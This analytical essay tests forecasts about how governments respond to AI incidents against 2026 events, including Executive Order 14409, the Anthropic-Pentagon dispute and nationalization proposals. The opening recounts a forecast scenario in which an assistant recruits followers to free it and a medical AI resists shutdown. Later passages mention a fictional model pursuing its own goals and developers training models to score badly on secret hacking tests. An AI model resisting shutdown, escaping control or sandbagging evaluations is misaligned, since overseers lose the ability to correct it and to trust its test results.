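Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) forecasts that AI incidents will lead to little effective regulation. In its scenario, hackers steal a drug company's AI model in the 2030s and publish it, and someone uses it to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. No major law follows, because the toll is "only" a thousand, and the incident is out of the news within a week. In other incidents, a personal assistant recruits lonely people who live near its data center into a cult meant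 to free it, and a medical AI resists being switched off until people physically destroy the facility. Hobbhahn compares the public's memory of such episodes to its memory of an oil spill in the 2010s. Voters demand regulation, much as they did for banks after 2008, but governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing except better poll ratings.

If a serious incident were followed by a lasting, binding law, that would be strong evidence against this picture. Hobbhahn wrote in April 2023 that he now expected many of the events he had set in the 2030s to happen before 2030, so the test may come sooner than the story implies.

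Stefan Schubert replied that the public indifference Hobbhahn described was implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, and one spill does not normally make them fear many more. Harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more. This is a modest claim, since Schubert predicted only a stronger reaction than the one to a spill. He would be wrong if the public were as indifferent to a comparable AI incident as Hobbhahn described.

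Someone can expect governments to react strongly to a crisis and still doubt that they will do enough. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. The pandemic was about as strong a warning about biological risks as anyone could ask for, yet he judged that the world's response fell short of what it would take to manage worse ones. Schubert's reply leaves open whether the response to a crisis would be adequate.

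### Why the same kind of disaster can change the law or leave it alone

Political scientists have studied this question outside AI for decades. For a book published in 1984, John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists keep refining, and the politics of elections, public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change lets someone join the three. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, and they have often spent years looking for a problem that their proposal could solve. Windows tend to close quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after one opens are usually too late.

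Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes influenced American policy more than hurricanes did, in part because scientists and engineers had organized around earthquake safety and had policies to propose, while no comparable group had formed around hurricanes.

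Oil spills are among the best examples of disasters that changed the law. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The *Deepwater Horizon* explosion of 2010 killed eleven people and spilled far more oil. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for some months and broke up the agency that had overseen it, but Congress passed no comparable overhaul of drilling safety. Hobbhahn's comparison therefore fits the decade he picked, but it wouldn't have fit 1989. Congress already had bills waiting that year and members who wanted to pass them, which explains the difference in a way that the size of the spills doesn't.

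Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions from their own experience. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* recounts how seeing a computer talk affected its author, and attributes most of that effect to years of earlier thinking. It argues that earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* complains that hardly anyone is working out what to do when one comes, and suggests that preparing for ambiguous incidents would be especially useful. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that the event itself should, among other things, come early enough to allow a response, make a visceral impression and surprise people.

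Warning shots are inherently ambiguous because the worst did not happen, so anyone inclined to dismiss one can call it a bug that engineers have since fixed.

An alarming event also does not determine what governments will want. *Warning Shots* uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik to show that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts, and notes that the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. But Sputnik led the United States to build rockets faster. A frightening demonstration of AI could likewise persuade a government that it needs more AI, and Aschenbrenner expected such demonstrations to lead to a national project.

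### 2023: a product people liked

ChatGPT barely counts as a focusing event in Birkland's terms, because people disagreed about what harm it might lead to. Its release still created an opportunity for new policy. The open letters and the Senate hearing gave officials a description of the problem. Political sponsors were available too, since Biden wanted an AI policy and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted a summit.

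Usable proposals mattered at least as much. AI companies already tested models for dangerous abilities before release, so governments could ask for the results without inventing a procedure. Biden's lawyers based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so it didn't need a vote in Congress. This made the measure quick to adopt, but also quick to remove when the administration changed in January 2025.

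Governments acted in 2023 without a crisis, so the strict version of the expectation was wrong. Yudkowsky's claim is harder to judge. He had written that leading researchers would believe AGI was imminent only when, among other things, an AI seemed pretty smart to them in conversation. He thought such an AI would already be an AGI. A later commenter on the essay asked whether ChatGPT, which did seem pretty smart, was therefore an AGI. Most researchers said no and continued to disagree about AGI. Yudkowsky was wrong that an AI would seem pretty smart only once AGI had arrived, but right that the next impressive system would not settle the argument.

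He also wrote that people would never, before the end, be able to treat AGI as imminent without fear of looking stupid. That prediction has held up less well, because speaking up became respectable after the extinction statement and the Senate hearing of 2023, well before anyone agreed on what to do.

### 2026: demonstrated hacking ability

Events moved faster in 2026, and their order is easy to mistake for a chain of causes.

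| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | Anthropic says it is too dangerous to release |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of an AI order | He does not want to get in the way of the American lead |
| June 2 | Trump signs a reduced version, Executive Order 14409 | AI brings "new national security considerations" |
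| June 12 | The government makes Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models | National security, by Anthropic's account |
| July | AI agents break into real companies | |
| August 1 | The White House completes a framework for testing models | The June order set the deadline |

The case for linking Mythos to the June order is good but circumstantial. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports, without naming a source, that officials are understood to have drawn up the order after concern about the hacking risks of Anthropic's models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the White House had become more aggressive about AI, partly at the urging of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The order mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced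 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) publicly justifies it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The best evidence is probably that the order proposes to measure only how well a powerful model hacks, which is the ability Anthropic had been warning about.

The July break-ins, by contrast, cannot have prompted the August framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the framework was ready weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, but it also quotes an official as saying that the framework had met a deadline set in June. That deadline fell exactly 60 days after Trump signed the order. The break-ins may have changed what officials wrote, but outsiders can't check that without the framework's text.

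The twelve days between the canceled signing and the real one fit Kingdon's account of policy change. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, Trump rejected the fuller draft only hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying that day that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Mythos was no more capable on June 2, when he signed the order, than on May 21, but the text had become weak enough for him to accept.

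The June order also built on an existing arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The order narrowed that arrangement to hacking and gave the intelligence and security agencies the leading role.

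In a national security memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. As with Sputnik, officials wanted the same capability that they saw as dangerous.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. It gives agencies 30 days to put the protection of federal systems first, and tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Only one short section concerns the release of new models. It sets up a process with four steps:

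1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
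4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. The order does not define who can be a trusted partner, but the Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example.

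The process gives the government no power to stop a release. Developers can decline to take part, and the order imposes no penalty on those that take part but ignore the testers' findings. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Biden's order had imposed a compulsory duty that depended on training computation, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Trump's order is voluntary and relies on direct measurement of a dangerous ability. It also covers less, since a model that could design a virus like the one in Hobbhahn's story would fall outside the process unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from safety, in the sense of making models act on human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

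The order was still a departure for this administration. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. BGR, a lobbying firm, thought a voluntary framework was a workable start, though it expected some complaints about the length of the review. The Congressional Research Service listed ways the framework could fail: major developers might stay out, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

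### Ten days later

The promise not to require licenses covered only the section it appeared in. The rest of the order left federal agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used some of them. In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on June 12 the government told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, though it said publicly that it disagreed with the government's decision.

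The government did not publish its letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it as an export controls directive based on "national security authorities". Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that the administration had moved to create exactly the licensing regime it had just disclaimed. A licensing regime has rules that apply to everyone before release, and this was a single letter to one company about products already on sale. Still, the effect on Anthropic's customers was harsher than most licensing would have been.

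The block may have damaged the voluntary scheme. A legal expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any developer would submit to government tests if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. But the block could also have strengthened the scheme, because a company that knows the Commerce Department can shut down a product after release may prefer to hear the NSA's objections beforehand. Which effect is larger depends on how much developers trust the tests, which are secret.

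### A framework that few people have read

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but the White House had not released it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

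More than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy favors the largest companies, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). The White House had previewed the framework for a selected group of firms that mostly excluded smaller developers and those that publish their models openly, so these developers didn't know the rules that their competitors had seen. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. By then, Anthropic had disclosed another AI hacking incident, the fourth of its kind.

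The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers already work for the agencies involved and have no financial stake in the result. It also calls for the standards institute to publish its criteria for trusted partners, since nobody can currently tell why one company qualifies and another does not.

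The administration says it is keeping the scheme voluntary because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but foreign governments could learn from a published test of offensive hacking what American agencies look for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the test questions, but it does little to justify withholding an unclassified document on how companies apply and what they must hand over. The federation's proposals would keep the benchmark classified and leave the final decision with the agencies, so the administration could accept them with little risk to security.

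### How the three claims did

| Claim | Attention | Action | Adequacy | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: no event will make it common knowledge that action is due | Right about continued disagreement | No forecast | No forecast, but disagreement has kept measures weak | No forecast, though the 2025 reversal fits |
| Hobbhahn: serious incidents fade and no major law follows | Wrong so far | Half right: executive measures, no federal testing law by July 2026 | Right so far | Too early |
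| Schubert: people will react more strongly than to an oil spill | Probably right | Right about the direction, if officials count as people | No forecast | No forecast |

Hobbhahn's low mark for attention comes with a large reservation, because nothing in 2023 or 2026 resembled the deaths in his story, and the government acted in June 2026, before the July break-ins. Officials who respond to a capability would presumably respond to a thousand deaths, but *Deepwater Horizon* shows that a deadly disaster can leave Congress unmoved. He has done better on legislation. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider, and bills had been proposed but none was in force. However, the secret framework doesn't fit well with the token laws in his story, because a government that wants credit from voters would normally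 let them read it.

Schubert's claim has been tested only indirectly. It concerned how the public would react to harm, but the clearest reactions so far came from officials and were about harm that had not yet happened. The July break-ins are closer to what he had in mind. They and the later incidents were still in the news in September, longer than the week Hobbhahn described, but no federal measure can be confidently traced to them.

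The smoke experiment explains governments' behavior less well than researchers'. Nobody in Latané and Darley's room was in charge of fire safety, but by 2026 the United States had a National Cyber Director who was responsible for dealing with hacking and didn't need to wait for others to act. No official had a comparable responsibility for the loss of control over AI, and the order that Trump signed doesn't address that danger.

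## The expectation that governments would take over AI projects

Executive Order 14409 left the AI companies privately owned and free to decline government testing. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner had both described governments taking control of the leading AI project. The officials in *AI 2027* consider doing this but hold off. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, proposed another possibility, in which the US government gradually gains control of the companies without needing to own them.

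Arguments about these forecasts are often confused because people use "nationalization" for anything from a defense contract to a seizure. Strictly, the term means that the state becomes the owner. A government has at least five other ways to influence an AI developer, and they differ in how far officials can override the company's managers.

| Form of control, weakest first | What the government gets | What the company can still do |
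|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | A look at new models, if the developer agrees | Decline |
| Minority shareholding | A share of the profits and perhaps some votes | Outvote the government |
| Purchasing power | A say over the terms of whatever it buys | Give up the business |
| Compulsory licensing | A veto over training or releasing a model | Choose its own projects, once it has a permit |
| State direction | Binding orders about what to build, for whom or under which managers | Keep its profits and go to court |
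| Nationalization | The company or its main project | Claim compensation |

Minority shareholding counts as weak control because the other owners can outvote a government that holds 5 percent, though a stake with special voting rights would give it much more control. Purchasing power varies the most in how much control it gives. A government can take its business elsewhere like any other customer, but if it also punishes the supplier for refusing its terms, it is close to giving orders.

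### Bostrom's chain of events

In a forecast that Carrigan quotes at length, Bostrom predicts that prestigious scientists will come to believe there is a substantial chance that superintelligence is imminent. Intelligence agencies would then start to monitor the people doing the research, and a project that showed enough progress could be "promptly nationalized".

The first event has partly happened. In May 2023, scientists and lab heads signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, but they did not say that superintelligence was near. Other prominent researchers disagreed with them about both the danger and the timing.

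The agencies got involved before scientists agreed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records that American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. A Pentagon counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. By June 2026 the National Security Agency was responsible for deciding which unreleased models qualified for government testing. Bostrom was right that the agencies would get close to the leading projects, but they mostly did so as customers and with the companies' consent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies also spy on the labs.

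He expected the monitoring to be harder than it is. He wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, while scanning and simulating whole brains would take a lot of physical equipment. Frontier models turned out to need data centers that cost billions of dollars and are difficult to hide. He had also considered an easier case, in which an agency monitors only the few best-funded projects, which is the case governments face.

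The third event has not happened in the United States. Bostrom wrote only that it could, so this doesn't refute him, but "promptly" looks doubtful under American law. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him that power. A president who wanted to own an AI company would probably need Congress to act first. Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In July 2008 it passed a law on the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a federal agency has run both since that September.

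Anthropic's contracts and clearance support Carrigan's complaint that Bostrom overlooked the industry's ties to the national security apparatus. Carrigan did not add that such ties give a government less reason to buy or seize a company, since it already has access to the company's models and can influence the company through contracts. But despite its close ties to the government, Anthropic did not obey the Pentagon in 2026.

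### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner's argument for a national effort, which he calls The Project, begins with a claim about what superintelligence is. He thinks it will be a weapon before it is anything else, strong enough to make the entire American arsenal probably obsolete by the early 2030s. From this he argues in *Situational Awareness* that a startup cannot be left in charge, for four reasons:

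- A private company can't keep Chinese spies from stealing the model, because that would take vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only the state can supply.
- Nobody would accept a chief executive, or a nonprofit's board, with sole command of something comparable to nuclear weapons.
- During a rapid takeoff, someone must decide within days whether to delay a training run over ambiguous safety results while a rival catches up, and he expects ordinary regulation to be far too slow for that.
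- Only a government can organize an alliance of democracies and stop other states from building superintelligence of their own.

Aschenbrenner uses two historical cases to predict how the government will take over AI projects. In early March 2020, American officials were still playing down COVID-19, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of the country's annual output. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government set up a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects the same slow and clumsy start with AI, then a sudden rush once leading scientists and executives agree on what is coming.

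Aschenbrenner says The Project need not be literal nationalization, though his critics often describe it that way, as do Cheng and Katzke. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the large cloud companies. The labs would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This counts as state direction in the table. His forecast differs from the others in having a single merged project led by the government.

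One objection is that AI is a general input to industry, more like electricity than like a bomb. In 1942 enriched uranium had one customer, and there were no shareholders to object. An AI lab sells to hospitals, banks and software firms, so a government that took it over would also be taking over a supplier of much of the economy. Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses can follow military ones, as when Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then applied what it had learned to the 707 airliner. This example supports him less than he suggests, because Boeing built the military product first, whereas a government would be taking over AI after it was already in wide civilian use.

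Cheng and Katzke add that a takeover would be legally and practically very difficult. When they wrote in 2024, more than $1 trillion of private money was already in the industry. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around their AI labs, so removing the labs would badly damage the rest of each company. The chipmaker Nvidia, which many takeover plans would have to include, was worth $3 trillion. American officials had also spent four decades moving work from the state to private companies, believing that competition produces more innovation.

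One reader answered that all of this treats AI as a normal technology, and that a government afraid enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. The rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that the reader is right. The two companies owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, and the government took control of them partly because they were so large. But they were collapsing and needed public money, while the AI companies can raise all the private money they want. The disagreement is mostly about how frightened officials will become, and neither side has a good way to forecast that.

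In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic on computing power in *Situational Awareness*, and in March 2026, Jamie Harris reviewed the essay's claims more broadly. A third review, from the essay's second anniversary in June 2026, lists three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as impossible to grade yet. The prediction of a government project is one of the open ones because national security agencies were more involved than before, but no Project existed and the deadline had not passed.

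Aschenbrenner's prediction that freely downloadable models would fall far behind secret ones, which the scorecard marked wrong, also matters for The Project. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind. If that is right, locking down American labs would preserve a lead of only months, which weakens the case for doing it. A commenter disagreed, saying that open models were still too far behind the frontier to make an arms race less urgent. Both could be right, because a short lead is less worth keeping secret but can make a government more anxious to protect it.

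### The government in *AI 2027*

The fictional government starts as a customer of OpenBrain and gains control of the company through its contracts. After Chinese spies steal a model early in 2027, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. In October a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be pursuing goals of its own, and the government expands its contract to create an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The officials consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea when employees protest.

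The government begins as a customer and within about a year is directing the work, though ownership does not change. Only the more hopeful ending goes further, with the president using the Defense Production Act to merge the leading projects, which comes quite close to Aschenbrenner's Project.

The scenario's officials and executives mostly share the goal of staying ahead of China and disagree about how much risk to accept in pursuing it. The story includes nothing like a government trying to drive a leading lab out of federal business. The prediction of an oversight committee can't be tested yet, because at the slower pace that the scenario's authors measured for 2025, the committee would not meet until about February 2029.

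### Soft nationalization and its thirteen levers

Because the United States has tried for decades to stay ahead of every rival in military power and technology, Cheng and Katzke expect it to tighten its control of the leading labs as AI becomes more important to both. They expect it to use whichever measures address the security concern of the moment, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. In a later exchange with readers, one of them guessed that this would take two to five years. He also distinguished owning a lab from controlling it, and said the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over hacking, weapons and what reaches China.

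They list thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups.

| Group | Levers | Nearest US federal action by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight of labs; management of labs; joint projects | A reporting duty, revoked in 2025; voluntary tests; Pentagon contracts; the Genesis Mission |
| Operational control | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models; chip export controls |
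| Security and containment | Rules on staff, secrecy of research, cybersecurity and containment | Clearances and security certificates for companies that sell to the government |
| Finance and ownership | Shareholdings; special rules on profits or taxes | Talk of equity stakes |

Each of the four groups has at least a rough match, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. Its thirteen levers cover almost anything a government might do to a company, so a match was nearly certain unless the US government did nothing. Three other claims in the forecast could more easily turn out wrong: that ownership will come last, if at all, that control will grow step by step, and that the United States will not slow its own AI development unless China agrees to do the same.

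Their illustrations are also more specific than the list. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 with salaries of tens of millions of dollars. In another, American spies learn late in 2029 of a Chinese breakthrough, and Washington responds with stronger controls. In both, the government is responding to a foreign rival, whereas the sharpest confrontation in 2026 began within the United States, over a contract.

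### Manhattan Projects in name

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI before China did. The proposal was more conventional than that phrase, which made it seem that Washington was following Aschenbrenner's essay from five months earlier. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue. The companies would stay private and separate, and the government would act mainly as a very large buyer, with a little state direction. Congress has not set up the program.

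When Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, it was also compared to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers could train AI models for science and use them to run experiments. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

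The federal government did start a national AI project on roughly the schedule Aschenbrenner expected, and it used the same analogy. But the project's purpose is to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The companies joined by agreement, kept their best models and their staff, and still compete with each other. The project therefore counts as voluntary access and purchasing, not as the start of The Project, in which the labs were supposed to merge.

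### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute of 2026 is better evidence, because the government wanted something from a leading lab and the lab refused.

Relations between Anthropic and the government had been good. When Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, it already supplied special versions of Claude to national security agencies. Its terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions were only contractual. By Judge Lin's account, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

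In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the law on surveillance had not foreseen what AI made possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

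On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to serve without restrictions.

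The two threats belong at different points in the table. They also contradict each other, since the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as too important to do without. The second threat, which Hegseth did not carry out, was pure state direction and the closest any American official is known to have come to commandeering a frontier lab.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had cut off access or begun canceling work, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons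 agency had sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Meanwhile, the government kept trying to do business with Anthropic. On March 4, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it.

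Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the results differ.

- **San Francisco.** Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that officials had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and that nothing in the statute allowed a ban on contractors' unrelated business. The government had by then backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could reach into a model and change it during an operation. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from whomever it liked.
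- **Washington.** On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

The wording of the two laws explains most of the difference. The statute in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The 2018 procurement law in the Washington case is broader. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the AI lawsuit website Bot Mutiny, the majority read it to cover manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority considered that enough for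 the law to apply. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces agreed limits is not the kind of danger the law was written for.

Neither ruling is certain to last. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, given its record of reversing rulings that favored the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider ban on the company is void.

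All four forecasts assumed that the state would want a leading lab closer, but in 2026 the administration pushed one away. It could do this because there were other labs. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. As long as several companies offer comparable models, a government can get most of what it wants by choosing among them, which it could no longer do if they were merged into a single project.

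The government's demand was also unexpected because writers who imagined more state control usually imagined the state restraining AI companies, or at least guarding their secrets. In this case, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its model and the government wanted them removed. This raises doubts about whether state control would make AI safer. It also raises doubts about leaving such limits to the companies, since Anthropic could not have enforced its own.

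Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would know that refusing the Secretary's terms could bring the same label. This may be the most lasting effect. If the exclusion survives, it could lead to a form of soft nationalization, in which AI companies follow the Pentagon's direction without any order under the Defense Production Act because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

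### Shares for the public

Talk of government ownership began in June 2026, but it had almost nothing to do with the takeovers that the scenarios expected. On June 5 Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Anthropic was staying out. Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), but no legal mechanism existed for this plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public stake to be 50%.

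Trump's argument was about money and popularity. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that he was still exploring the idea on June 22 and thought Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. In early July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give American sovereign funds 5 percent of its shares, according to a Financial Times story that Moon (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent would be worth about $42.5 billion, and Sanders's 50 percent would be worth ten times as much.

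It is unclear what became of Altman's suggestion after July. A 5 percent stake would not have let the government decide what OpenAI trains or when it releases a model. It could even weaken government control, because a government that profits from a company's growth has a reason to regulate it less strictly.

Of the four forecasts, only Cheng and Katzke's allowed for anything similar. They listed shareholdings as a possible lever, and they thought the US government might treat the labs' profits specially if the labs came to hold a large share of the country's corporate wealth. But they had expected national security to drive most of the process, and it was hardly involved here.

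### Arguments over state ownership

People with very different aims now argue for public ownership. Sanders wants the public to have a large share of the wealth. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it when other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Aschenbrenner, from the other end of politics, reached a similar conclusion about control. He trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than AI companies' internal rules, which he says failed their first test.

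Some people want the government to be in command without owning anything. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Judge Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He thinks the armed forces need dependable terms, which a contract can provide.

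Opponents on the right see government ownership as an old mistake. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technology eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for calling Democrats socialists for years and now giving the federal government stakes in private companies.

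If the government had owned Anthropic at the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, there would have been no independent company to refuse the Pentagon or sue. The dispute gives some support to Aschenbrenner's faith in the courts, because a judge ruled against the president and the Secretary of Defense, but she could do so only because the company was independent enough to bring the case. On the other side, it is uncomfortable that the limits on military AI should depend on whether one chief executive says no. The obvious remedy would be for Congress to set those limits by law, which public ownership would not achieve by itself.

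### Which forecast fits best

| Forecast | What it expected | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Monitoring, then possibly nationalization | Agencies close to several labs; no nationalization | Right about the agencies, wrong about what would bring them in; the rest undecided |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One merged project under state direction by 2027 or 2028 | Competing companies; national programs that leave them alone | Open, with little sign of it so far |
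| Cheng and Katzke, 2024 | Growing control through many levers, without ownership | Contracts, one shutdown order, one exclusion, voluntary tests | Best fit, though its breadth made a good fit easy |
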